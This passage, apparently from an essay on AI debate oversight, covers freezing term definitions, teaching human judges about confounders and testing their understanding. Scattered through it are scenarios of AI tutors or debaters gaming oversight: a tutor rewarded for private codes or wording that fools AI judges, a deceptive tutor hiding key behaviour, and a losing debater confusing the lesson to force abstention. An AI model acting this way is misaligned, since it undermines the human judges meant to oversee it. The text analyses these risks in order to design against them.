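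5. If the two sides still disagree, a referee who has seen the entries and the cases, but not the arguments, chooses the wording. The referee can also give the two meanings different names.
6. The designers freeze the glossary before the tutor finishes the lesson. The judge gets each entry with one case where the term applies and a similar case where it doesn't.
7. If a debater later uses a frozen term in another sense, the referee strikes out the claim. Debaters use cross-examination for any term that comes up after the freeze.

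Ten copies are better than three because an entry can be vague even when most copies would read it the same way. If 80% of copies would read a case one way and 20% the other, three copies will all agree about half the time, and the vagueness will be missed. Ten copies will all agree only about 11% of the time.

In the infection case, suppose A's debater proposes the loose definition of a confounder and adds that a fair comparison must split the table by any confounder. B's debater submits infection after the operation as a borderline case. All ten copies reply that infection is a confounder and that the table should be split. B's debater then shows that the split would hide the benefit of preventing infection, so A's debater has to rewrite the entry to require that a confounder influence which treatment the patient gets. A's argument then fails before the debate begins, because infection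 no longer qualifies as a confounder.

B's debater could try something similar in the original case, where stone size is a confounder, by proposing that a variable counts as one only if doctors recorded it as their reason for choosing the treatment. A's debater would submit a case in which doctors chose treatments based on stone size but recorded no reason. The entry would exclude stone size there, even though it distorts the totals just as much.

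The referee has a precedent in the OpenAI debates. Barnes and Christiano describe a "question-definer", who told the debaters what the wording of a problem meant without seeing the debate or the answer. The question-definer didn't need to know more physics than the judge, because they only had to interpret ordinary sentences. But a referee who has to choose between two definitions of a confounder needs to understand the subject.

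The whole procedure is untested, and it works only if someone has a reason to attack a bad definition. Debaters built from one model may share a bad definition, and copies of that model would then pass every test. A human expert should therefore supply some of the borderline cases, including at least one where the term seems to apply but the usual conclusion is wrong.

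## Writing the lesson

The lesson has to teach the judge to apply the definition of a confounder to a table they have never seen, because the verdict will depend on it. A frozen glossary gives the judge an agreed definition, but people can often repeat a definition without being able to use it.

### Examples, non-examples and worked problems

A learner who sees only one example has to guess which of its features matter. A judge whose only example of a confounder is kidney stone size might conclude that confounders are physical measurements, or that they always reverse a comparison. An example from another field corrects the first idea. A non-example, which resembles the examples but falls outside the concept, shows the concept's limits. Infection after the operation is a good non-example because it differs from stone size only in causal order. Teachers call such pairs contrasting cases.

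Adults can hold only a few new ideas in mind at once. A beginner who has to remember a definition, work out success rates and look for the causal order may lose track of all three. In a worked problem, the teacher writes out every step so the learner can think about why each step follows. Worked problems help less as the learner improves, so a lesson can start with a complete solution and end with a problem the learner solves alone.

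People also overlook chances to use what they have learned. Gick and Holyoak told people a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, then asked them how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions. As Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) recount, people often missed the connection until somebody pointed it out, and then applied it easily. A lesson just before a debate works as such a hint, but the judge may need another if the concept comes up later. The lesson should therefore name the situation that calls for the concept, such as any comparison between groups that could be divided further.

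### The mathematics of teaching by example

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how few examples an idealised learner needs. They treat a concept as a rule that answers yes or no for every possible case. The learner starts with a set C of concepts that might be the right one. A teaching sequence for a concept c is a list of cases with correct answers that fits c and nothing else in C. The teaching dimension of C is the number of examples that its hardest concept needs, if the teacher chooses them as well as possible:

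TD(C) = the maximum, over every c in C, of the length of the shortest teaching sequence for c.

Suppose a hospital operates on every kidney stone above a certain size, and a new doctor has to learn the cut-off from 1,000 stones laid out in order of size. A helpful teacher needs only two examples, the largest stone the hospital leaves alone and the smallest it operates on. If the doctor instead chooses which stones to ask about, starting with the middle one, each answer can halve the remaining possibilities, and about ten questions are enough. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem in which a learner needs roughly 1,000 random examples to find a cut-off to within a thousandth of the range.

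Many concepts require several conditions at once. If a case has n yes-or-no features and the concept requires particular values for r of them, the teaching dimension is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, a result by Goldman and Kearns that *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* (2011) uses to show how powerful good teaching can be. A confounder has to meet two conditions, so r is 2. With ten features to consider, four examples are enough:

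1. a confounder;
2. another confounder that differs from it in every feature that doesn't matter;
3. a variable that influences the outcome but not the choice of treatment;
4. a variable that influences the choice of treatment but not the outcome.

The first two examples rule out every irrelevant feature, and the last two show that both conditions are necessary.

Other concepts that sound simple take far more examples. Suppose a learner knows that at most one of 100 hospitals keeps unreliable records. If hospital 37 is the exception, a single example teaches this. If there is no exception, the teacher needs all 100 examples, because each rules out only one possibility. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that for some rules built only from "and" and "or", the number of examples grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even with a helpful teacher. A teacher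 who can talk may be able to avoid this by stating the rule, so a lesson should contain a definition as well as examples.

These results also assume that the learner already considers the right concept a possibility, remembers every example, trusts the answers and drops any idea that conflicts with one of them. A judge with a concept gap may not meet the first condition. Someone who has never considered that causal order could matter won't discover that it does by comparing tables, however well the teacher chooses them.

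Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every learner who meets these conditions. This rules out private codes, such as an agreement that showing case number 37 means "concept 37". The requirement matters if designers train an AI tutor with AI judges, because the judges might reward a code that conveys the answer without teaching the concept.

Real judges also differ. Zhu and colleagues note that, in general, no single set of examples is ideal for all learners when they learn in different ways. The teacher can choose the set that works best on average or the one that works best for the weakest learner. If the same lesson will prepare thousands of judges, designers should at least check how the weakest ones do.

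### Why borderline examples can fail

People don't have the perfect memory that the theory assumes, and this changes which examples work best. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, Patil, Zhu and colleagues taught 600 people to sort lines into two categories by length. The participants saw 20 lines one at a time and learned after each guess whether they were right. Some trained on lines close to the boundary between the categories, some on lines far from it, some on lines spread across the range, and some on a random selection. They all then sorted 60 lines without feedback.

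People who had trained close to the boundary did worse than everyone else, including those with random examples, although a learner with a perfect memory should do equally well with the first three sets. Almost all participants (97%) could tell which of the two lines nearest the boundary was longer, so eyesight wasn't the problem. Patil and colleagues attribute the result to memory, because people recall only a few examples when they make a decision and easily mix up examples from either side of a boundary. Their model of a learner with this limitation predicted errors on 39.7% of test lines after training near the boundary and 24.5% after training far from it. The lowest possible error rate was 21.6%, because the correct category was partly random.

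The perfect pair of kidney stones would therefore make a poor lesson for people. Sorting lines without a stated rule is different from learning a definition, but the result is still a reason to begin with clear cases. The two kidney-stone tables are clear cases because neither leaves any doubt about the causal order. A stone that grew while the patient was waiting for an operation would be a borderline case, which a lesson can leave until later.

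### Analogies that correct one another

Teachers often explain a new idea by comparing it with a familiar one. Gray and Holyoak (2021) discuss an analogy between a cell and a restaurant kitchen. Unlike cells, kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, but Gray and Holyoak argue that the analogy can still be valuable if the teacher recognises its shortcomings.

Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988), in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, are more worried about analogies. They found that medical students often reduced a complicated concept to the part an analogy covered. For example, teachers compare blood vessels to household pipes. The analogy explains resistance, which depends mainly on the width of the pipe. But blood vessels also stretch, and the heart has to accelerate the blood with every beat. Both add to the opposition that blood meets. The students knew that blood vessels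 stretch, but they thought this mattered only because it changes a vessel's width, so they treated its effect as a kind of resistance.

The students had usually encountered the full explanation, and Spiro and colleagues report that such errors occurred even when teachers and textbooks stressed an analogy's faults. The researchers recommend paying more attention to where an analogy breaks down and adding further analogies, each correcting something an earlier one got wrong. The second remedy looks more promising because warnings so often failed. However, the evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for the remedies, since the errors were found in open-ended discussions with students and not in a comparison of teaching methods.

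To explain confounding, a teacher might describe two runners who test different training plans. If one has to run uphill, a fair comparison adjusts for the hill. A judge who learns only this may decide to adjust for every difference between the runners. The teacher can then add that one runner tires early because that runner's plan neglected stamina, so adjusting for the tiredness would hide the plan's main fault.

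### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

All these methods need a teacher who can identify the concept, but a superhuman AI system's concept may exist only as a pattern of numbers inside a network. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. Human concepts may not cover everything such a network has learned. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) identified human concepts in a different chess network with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

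In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that people lacked, then teach them to four grandmasters.

1. They selected positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. The network represents each board position as a list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a second list, v, whose product with z was at least as high at every step of the preferred sequence as at the same step of the worse ones. In symbols, they minimised ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of v's entries, tends to make most of them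 zero. Each v was a candidate concept, and other positions that met the same conditions were examples of it.
3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program less than 20% of the time. It trained on some of the examples and took a test on others. Students learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
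4. They checked whether the concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave a closer match. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for each person. They first tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves, but no names or explanations for the concepts. Finally they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

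| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that same square. The resulting positions differed only in the pawn's advance, which weakened Black's king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. Without the advance, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

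Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With these rises and falls, the usual calculation across 13 concepts gives at least about 0.32, so the gain is less certain than they suggest.

The study also had no control group to show how grandmasters would have done on the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the two tests, but with so few of them, the second set could still have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also simply have learned to look for strange moves, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

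The study is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from examples alone, but an oversight judge has a harder job. The grandmasters already knew almost everything people know about chess, and they had to choose moves rather than assess arguments for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that even they found it hard to say exactly what a concept's examples had in common. A judge could learn to recognise such examples and still be unable to tell whether a debater was describing the concept correctly.

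### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues used puzzles, so they didn't need words. But debaters need names for concepts, and *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing human languages are inadequate for what AI models learn. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way to add vocabulary. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added an invented word to a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, and adjusted only that word's embedding until using the word in a request produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence.

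They next asked the model what the word meant. To test its explanation, they replaced the word in the request with the explanation and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Across seven simple concepts, the invented words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the intended behaviour. The model's longer explanations closed 83%, and its best one-word synonyms closed 39%.

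For the word that produced single-sentence answers, the model suggested a very odd synonym, "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened answers from a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym because it works on models but makes no sense to people.

The experiment tested the explanations only on models, and people already have words for all seven concepts, which include flattery and brevity, so it is unclear whether a model could explain an unfamiliar concept to a person this way. The experiment also shows a risk in testing lessons on AI judges. A tutor could find wording that improves the AI judges' verdicts but would baffle a human judge.

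### A tutor that keeps track of the learner

A written lesson stays the same even if the judge misunderstands it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model teach people about itself through conversation. Interpretability researchers usually inspect a model's internal workings, but in agentic interpretability the model takes the initiative in explaining. Over many turns, it works out what the person knows and where they are confused, and uses this to choose what to explain next, so that the person comes to understand the model better.

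Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, gives a new concept a name, and sets puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. To check whether the player has learned the concept, a tester asks them to predict whether it applies in new positions and compares the predictions with the model's answers. Kim and colleagues propose this for research and report no experiment on whether it works.

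They warn that the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could leave out the behaviour that matters most, so they consider direct inspection of the model's internals better suited to high-stakes safety work. Even a cooperative model often can't explain why it behaves as it does. They suggest that researchers question a model while altering parts of its network, and check whether its explanations match the effects. This would make it harder for a deceptive model to keep its explanations consistent.

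This warning applies to oversight protocols, whose designers can't assume that the model is honest. A tutor that can identify what the judge misunderstands can also predict which errors the judge is likely to miss. Each judge would also have a different conversation with the tutor, so the debaters couldn't check the lesson beforehand. A reasonable compromise is to fix the text of the lesson in advance and let the tutor choose only which practice problems come next, from a list that both debaters have checked.

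### Trials of AI tutors

AI tutors have had mixed results with school and university subjects. The important measure is how well people do afterwards without the tutor. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used only their books and notes, a second also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third also had a version instructed to withhold the answers and give hints that teachers had helped to prepare. All the students then took an exam without AI.

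| Compared with books and notes | Practice score | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot could get answers without learning how to find them. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the large improvement on practice problems did not carry over to the exam. A judge who solves every practice problem with a tutor's help may likewise have learned very little.

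*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. For one topic, half of the students worked with an AI tutor at home while the others attended a class built around group problem-solving. The groups swapped for the next topic. On tests straight after the lessons, the median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class. The typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor and 60 minutes in class. The researchers had put step-by-step solutions into the tutor's instructions, so it did not have to work out the physics.

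An immediate test is weak evidence of what students will remember next month, but that matters less for a judge who gives a verdict the same day. The greater difference is that neither trial used a tutor with a stake in what the students concluded. The Harvard tutor also taught from solutions that experts had already checked. The results are therefore most relevant to a neutral tutor with a vetted lesson.

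### A lesson on confounders

The sample lesson below is for a judge who is about to read the kidney-stone debate. It never mentions kidney stones, and it gives equal space to cases where splitting a table helps and where it doesn't. It states the rule first, in case the judge has never thought about causal order, and then uses the four kinds of example from the teaching-dimension result. The first two cases use the same table, and the last is a problem for the judge to solve. Nobody has tested the lesson, and it leaves out harder cases, such as a variable that only reflects an unrecorded cause.

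#### When to split a table

You can compare two treatments across everyone at once, or split people into groups and compare the treatments within each group. The two methods sometimes give different answers, and choosing between them depends on two questions about whatever defines the groups.

1. Did it influence who got which treatment?
2. Does it influence the result?

If both answers are yes, the variable is a confounder, and you should split the table by it. If the treatment came first and changed the variable, the answer to the first question is no, and you should use the totals.

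A gardener gives one fertiliser, Red, to 100 plants and another, Blue, to 100 more. The table shows how many bore fruit.

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Group 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All plants | 66 of 100 (66%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Suppose group 1 grew in the shade and group 2 in the sun, and the gardener used Red mostly in the shade. Shade is a confounder because it influenced the choice of fertiliser and also makes fruit less likely, so we should split the table by group. Red is better in both groups. Blue has the higher total only because most of its plants were in the sun.

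Now suppose the gardener chose the fertiliser for each plant by tossing a coin. Group 1 caught mildew later in the summer and group 2 did not. Mildew makes fruit less likely, but it came too late to influence the choice of fertiliser. Only 20 Blue plants caught it, compared with 80 Red ones, so Blue gave better protection. The totals, which show that Blue is better, are the right figures to use because splitting the table by group would hide that protection.

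It may help to think of a race between runners with different training plans. You should allow for shade, which is like a hill that only one of them has to climb, but not for mildew, which is like tiredness caused by a bad training plan.

A confounder can change the size of a difference without reversing it. At North driving school, 82 of 100 learners pass their test, and at South, 53 of 100 do. But North attracts more people who have driven before, and they pass more often. Among experienced drivers, 90% pass at North and 85% at South. Among beginners, 50% pass at North and 45% at South. Experience is a confounder even though nobody assigned the learners to a school. North is still ahead after you split the results by experience, but by 5 points instead of 29.

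Here is one to try yourself before you read the answer. Two other driving schools divide their learners by surname, with one taking A to M and the other N to Z. Is surname a confounder?

Surname determines which school people attend but has no effect on how well they drive, so there is no reason to split the table by it.

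## Checking that the judge has understood

The sample lesson ends by asking whether surname is a confounder. A judge who guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the designers need a better test before the debate begins. Asking judges whether they understood the lesson would also be unreliable, because people often believe they have understood an explanation when they haven't.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

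In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people overrate how well they can explain the way things work, and named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure.

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a 7-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
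2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. A later estimate put the effect at 0.49 standard deviations. The illusion of understanding was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a judge who knows that confounders make comparisons unfair may feel ready for the debate without being able to recognise a confounder.

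The illusion of understanding depends partly on how researchers test for it. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people who had explained helicopters or zippers also lowered their ratings of how well they understood speedometers, which they had not explained. Some of the drop may therefore be a general loss of confidence. When the experiment also included common procedures, the illusion disappeared.

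Technical words can make a poor explanation more satisfying. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. One explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was circular, adding little beyond the fact that crushing candy can produce light. Adding jargon about colliding "charged leptons" to explanations like this raised average satisfaction from about 2.8 to 3.5, although people found them no easier to understand. Even invented jargon raised satisfaction. People seem to notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. A judge might react the same way to a debater who says that the totals mislead "because of confounding". Circular explanations lost some of their appeal when people had to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation.

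### Confidence after an AI explains something

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, asked 102 university students four questions, such as how zippers work. One group put the questions to a version of ChatGPT that returned prepared texts, another read the same texts on a screen, and a third got no help. The students predicted how well they could explain each answer, wrote their explanations and then rated them. On a 7-point scale, the drop from prediction to rating was 0.54 points larger in the chatbot group than in the reading group (p = 0.030), and 0.90 points larger than in the group with no help. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than the reading group. Because the texts were identical, asking for them seems to have made the difference. This is another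 reason to give judges a fixed written lesson instead of a conversation.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbots in a study of 85 people, most of them students. One task gave people six to eight minutes to learn an academic concept. Those with an ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but scored only 1.90 out of 3 on their written answers. Those whose chatbot encouraged self-explanation rated themselves lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36. The four groups' scores did not differ significantly on this task (p = 0.156), so the ranking is uncertain. The differences were significant on a harder logic puzzle, where people whose chatbot gave hints clearly outscored those with the ordinary one.

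A lesson is a ready-made summary, whoever writes it, and learning from one may also leave people with less to say. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Those who learned about a topic from an AI summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than those who searched the web, even when the core facts were the same. infoDOCKET's *AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) describes a blind comparison in which 1,501 people rated the advice that participants wrote afterwards and found it less helpful and less informative when the participants had used AI.

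Other results support this. In the small trial reported in *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, medical students felt more confident with a chatbot, but their test scores did not significantly improve. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that written explanations raised people's ratings of both their understanding and their trust in an AI system. A tutor rewarded for such ratings could earn a high reward with an explanation that only feels clear. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found that an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its answer whether or not it was correct. Only arguments both for and against the answer helped people distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

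But self-ratings can be accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw its explanation. The group that saw explanations also gave the most favourable ratings of understanding and clarity. So a judge who reports understanding the lesson may well be right, but the designers can't tell from the report alone.

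Background and effort are also poor substitutes for a test. *ReLay* (2026) measured how well 50 people understood plain-language summaries, with and without a chatbot. Education, health literacy and familiarity with the topic did not reliably predict their scores. The number and length of their messages did not predict how much the chatbot helped, although a study of this size could have missed modest effects.

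### Six kinds of question

A comprehension check should make judges use the concept. The questions below are for the judge of the kidney-stone debate, but none mentions kidney stones, because anyone who wrote an answer key for a question about the disputed table would be deciding the case for the judge.

A recall question is the easiest to write and mark.

> Which two questions tell you whether a variable is a confounder?

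One way to check whether a judge has understood confounding is to ask what they would need to know about a variable to decide whether it is a confounder. The answer is whether the variable influenced who got which treatment and whether it influences the result. A judge who can't answer probably didn't read the lesson carefully, but one who answers correctly may only have memorised a sentence.

Sorting new cases requires the judge to apply that sentence.

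> A hospital compares how soon patients go home after taking one of two painkillers. Doctors gave the stronger drug mostly to patients who arrived in severe pain, and such patients tend to stay longer. Both drugs can cause nausea, which delays some patients' discharge. Should the hospital split the patients by pain on arrival, by nausea, by both or by neither?

The hospital should split the patients by pain on arrival only, because nausea is an effect of the drugs. Wrong answers also help show what the judge has misunderstood. A judge who picks "both" may have learned the loose definition of a confounder, in which anything associated with the treatment and the result counts. But the question lists the variables that might matter, and in a real debate the judge may have to notice them unprompted.

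Predicting an outcome tests whether the judge knows how a confounder distorts a total.

> Ana and Ben are equally good swimming teachers. Each gets 80% of adults and 40% of children to swim a length. Last year, each taught 50 adults and 50 children. This year, Ana teaches 10 adults and 90 children, and Ben teaches 90 adults and 10 children. What happens to their overall success rates?

Ana's rate falls from 60% to 44% and Ben's rises from 60% to 76%. A judge who expects no change has missed the main idea. But a judge who is good at arithmetic could answer correctly without knowing when to split a table.

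Finding a planted error is closer to what the judge will do in the debate.

> A company tossed a coin to decide which workers got a new chair. Those who got it took less sick leave. The company argues in its report: "Fewer workers with the new chair had back pain by the end, and back pain causes sick leave. To make the comparison fair, we compared workers with and without back pain separately. Sick leave was then equal, so the new chair makes no difference." What is wrong with this argument?

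The chair may have prevented the back pain, so the split hides its benefit. If every argument in the check contains an error, a judge can do well by objecting to everything, much as some mock jurors became suspicious of both experts without learning to spot bad research. Some of the arguments should therefore be sound, and the judge should have to say whether each one contains an error.

Explaining the idea back reveals reasoning that a multiple-choice answer conceals.

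> A friend says that the hospital with the lowest death rate must be the best. Without using the word "confounder", explain why this could be wrong. Then give an example of something you should not adjust for when comparing hospitals.

A marker can give the judge's answer one point each for saying that some hospitals get sicker patients, that sicker patients are more likely to die anyway, and that an infection caught through poor care is part of a hospital's performance. A list like this matters because style can sway markers. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to rate explanations that others had written, and those that kept the jargon from an original text got higher ratings. Marking takes time and requires someone who understands the concept, and a judge who writes badly may understand more than the answer shows.

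Any of these formats can produce a transfer item, as long as the case is not in the lesson. A demanding item requires the judge to notice that the concept applies. For example, it might describe two job-training courses that each took 100 people and include a table showing how many found work.

| | Course X | Course Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Group 2 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |
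| Everyone | 35 of 100 (35%) | 65 of 100 (65%) |

> 1. People in group 1 had been out of work for more than a year, and the job centre sent most such people to Course X. Which course worked better?
> 2. Now suppose the job centre assigned people by lottery. During the course, people in group 2 earned a certificate that employers value, and people in group 1 did not. Which course worked better?

The answers are X and then Y, because the certificate is an effect of the course. The lesson also uses one table in two ways, so a judge may guess that the answers differ. The designers can prevent this by changing the numbers and placing the two questions far apart. Transfer items give the best evidence that a judge can use the concept elsewhere (the related questions in Carro and colleagues' experiment served a similar purpose). But the judge answers transfer items minutes after a lesson on the subject,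 with nobody arguing for the wrong answer.

### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the check has ten questions with two possible answers each, and the pass mark is eight. If a judge gets each question right with probability p, the chance of passing is

45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

The terms are the chances of getting exactly eight, nine and ten answers right. There are 45 ways to get two answers wrong, ten ways to get one wrong, and one way to get none wrong, which makes 56 ways to pass. For a guesser, p is 0.5 and all 1,024 possible sets of answers are equally likely, so the chance of passing is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. A judge who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time.

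| Ten questions | Guesser passes | Judge who is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two choices, pass mark 8 | 5.5% | 93% |
| The same, with one retake | 10.6% | 99.5% |
| The same, with two retakes | 15.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Two choices, pass mark 9 | 1.1% | 74% |
| The same, with one retake | 2.1% | 93% |
| Two choices, pass mark 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| Four choices, pass mark 8 | 0.04% | 93% |
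| The same, with two retakes | 0.12% | Over 99.9% |
| Four choices, pass mark 6 | 2.0% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that each retake has new questions and that the judge learns nothing in between. With two answer choices per question, a pass mark of nine with one retake is better than a pass mark of eight with a single attempt, because the good judge passes equally often and the guesser passes less than half as often. Requiring a perfect score would exclude about two-thirds of good judges.

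Offering four choices per question instead of two makes a large difference, provided that the wrong answers are plausible. If the judge can immediately dismiss two of them, only two choices remain. Four choices also make it harder to pass with only a partial understanding of the lesson. If a judge knows 40% of the answers, guesses the rest, and needs eight out of ten to pass, two choices per question give an average score of 70% and a 38% chance of passing, which rises to 76% with two retakes. With four choices, the average score is 55% and the chance of passing a single attempt is only 10%.

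The formula also assumes that errors on different questions are independent, but a judge with a misconception gets the same kind of question wrong every time. Suppose only two of the ten questions involve an effect of the treatment. A judge who has learned the loose definition gets those two wrong and the other eight right, so the judge always passes and then gives the wrong verdict in the infection version of the kidney-stone case.

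Scoring the questions in pairs prevents this. Each pair has one confounder and one effect of the treatment, like the two job-training questions, and the judge earns a point only if both answers are right. A judge who always splits the table scores zero. With five pairs, a pass mark of four and one retake, a guesser passes 3.1% of the time, and a judge who is right 90% of the time on each question passes 94% of the time. A judge who always recognises confounders but guesses about effects passes 34% of the time, so important verdicts may need more pairs.

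A pass is also weaker evidence of understanding when the lesson is poor. Suppose judges get one attempt at ten two-choice questions and need eight correct answers to pass. If half of the judges have learned to answer correctly 90% of the time and the other half are guessing, about 6% of those who pass will be guessers. If the lesson is so poor that only a fifth have learned and the rest are guessing, that share rises to 19%. A low pass rate is therefore a reason to fix the lesson before trusting the few who passed.

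### Who should write the test

The teacher shouldn't write the test, or even see the questions. A teacher who wants good results could choose easy questions or reuse the lesson's own examples. An honest teacher who believes the loose definition would build the same mistake into the answer key, and every judge would appear to have understood. The debaters have a different conflict of interest, since each would like a test that favors their side's framing.

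A better arrangement is for an expert who has not read the lesson to write the questions from the frozen glossary.

1. The expert writes several times as many questions as one check needs, and software draws a random selection for each judge. Retakes then have new questions.
2. Two other experts answer the questions without seeing the key. If they disagree with it, the expert rewrites or drops the question.
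3. Each debater may object that a question is ambiguous or that its answer is wrong. The referee who settled the glossary rules on the objection. The tutor sees none of this.
4. Some judges take the test without the lesson. On ten two-choice questions, they should average about five. If they average seven or eight, either the wording gives away the answers or these judges don't need the lesson.
5. After each round of checks, the expert retires any questions that may have leaked.

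If no human expert is available, an AI model from a different developer could write the questions. That model might share the tutor's misconceptions, so people should at least work through the cases they can solve by arithmetic.

### When a judge fails

The designers can teach the judge again, find another judge, or record that this judge has no verdict to give.

Reteaching makes sense when the wrong answers form a pattern. A judge who splits every table needs more cases like the chair and the certificate, and rereading the same lesson probably won't help. The second lesson should come from a prepared set that both debaters have seen and explain the mistake without revealing answers to questions the judge may see again. One retake seems a reasonable limit.

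Replacing a judge who fails the check is quicker if many people are available. But it can hide a bad lesson, because the designers will eventually find someone who passes by luck or who already knew the concept. They should record both the verdict and how many judges failed.

When a judge abstains, the question gets no verdict from them. This is the right result when reteaching fails and there is nobody else to ask, and it is much better than a confident guess. To discourage guessing, judges should receive the same pay whether they pass or fail, and each question should have an "I don't know" option. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes people who were highly confident whether they were right or wrong, so this option can supplement the pass mark but not replace it.

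Abstentions can also distort an AI system's training. If a win scores 1 point, a loss scores -1 and an abstention scores 0, a debater with a 20% chance of winning expects to lose 0.6 points and would be better off if the judge failed the check. It therefore has a reason to make the lesson confusing, for instance by raising pointless objections, which the referee should be able to reject. Abstentions will also be most common for the hardest concepts, so the system would get the least training feedback where people find it hardest to supervise. Those questions should go to an expert judge where possible.

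### When the check selects for agreement

A comprehension check can change the verdict without teaching anybody anything. Suppose 100 judges ignore the lesson. Half of them always split a table and the other half always use the totals, so a vote on the kidney stones would be tied. They then take a check in which eight of the ten tables should be split. The answer key is correct, but the judges who always split score eight and pass, while the others score two and fail. The 50 who pass vote unanimously for treatment A, and they would do the same in the infection version, where the right answer is B.

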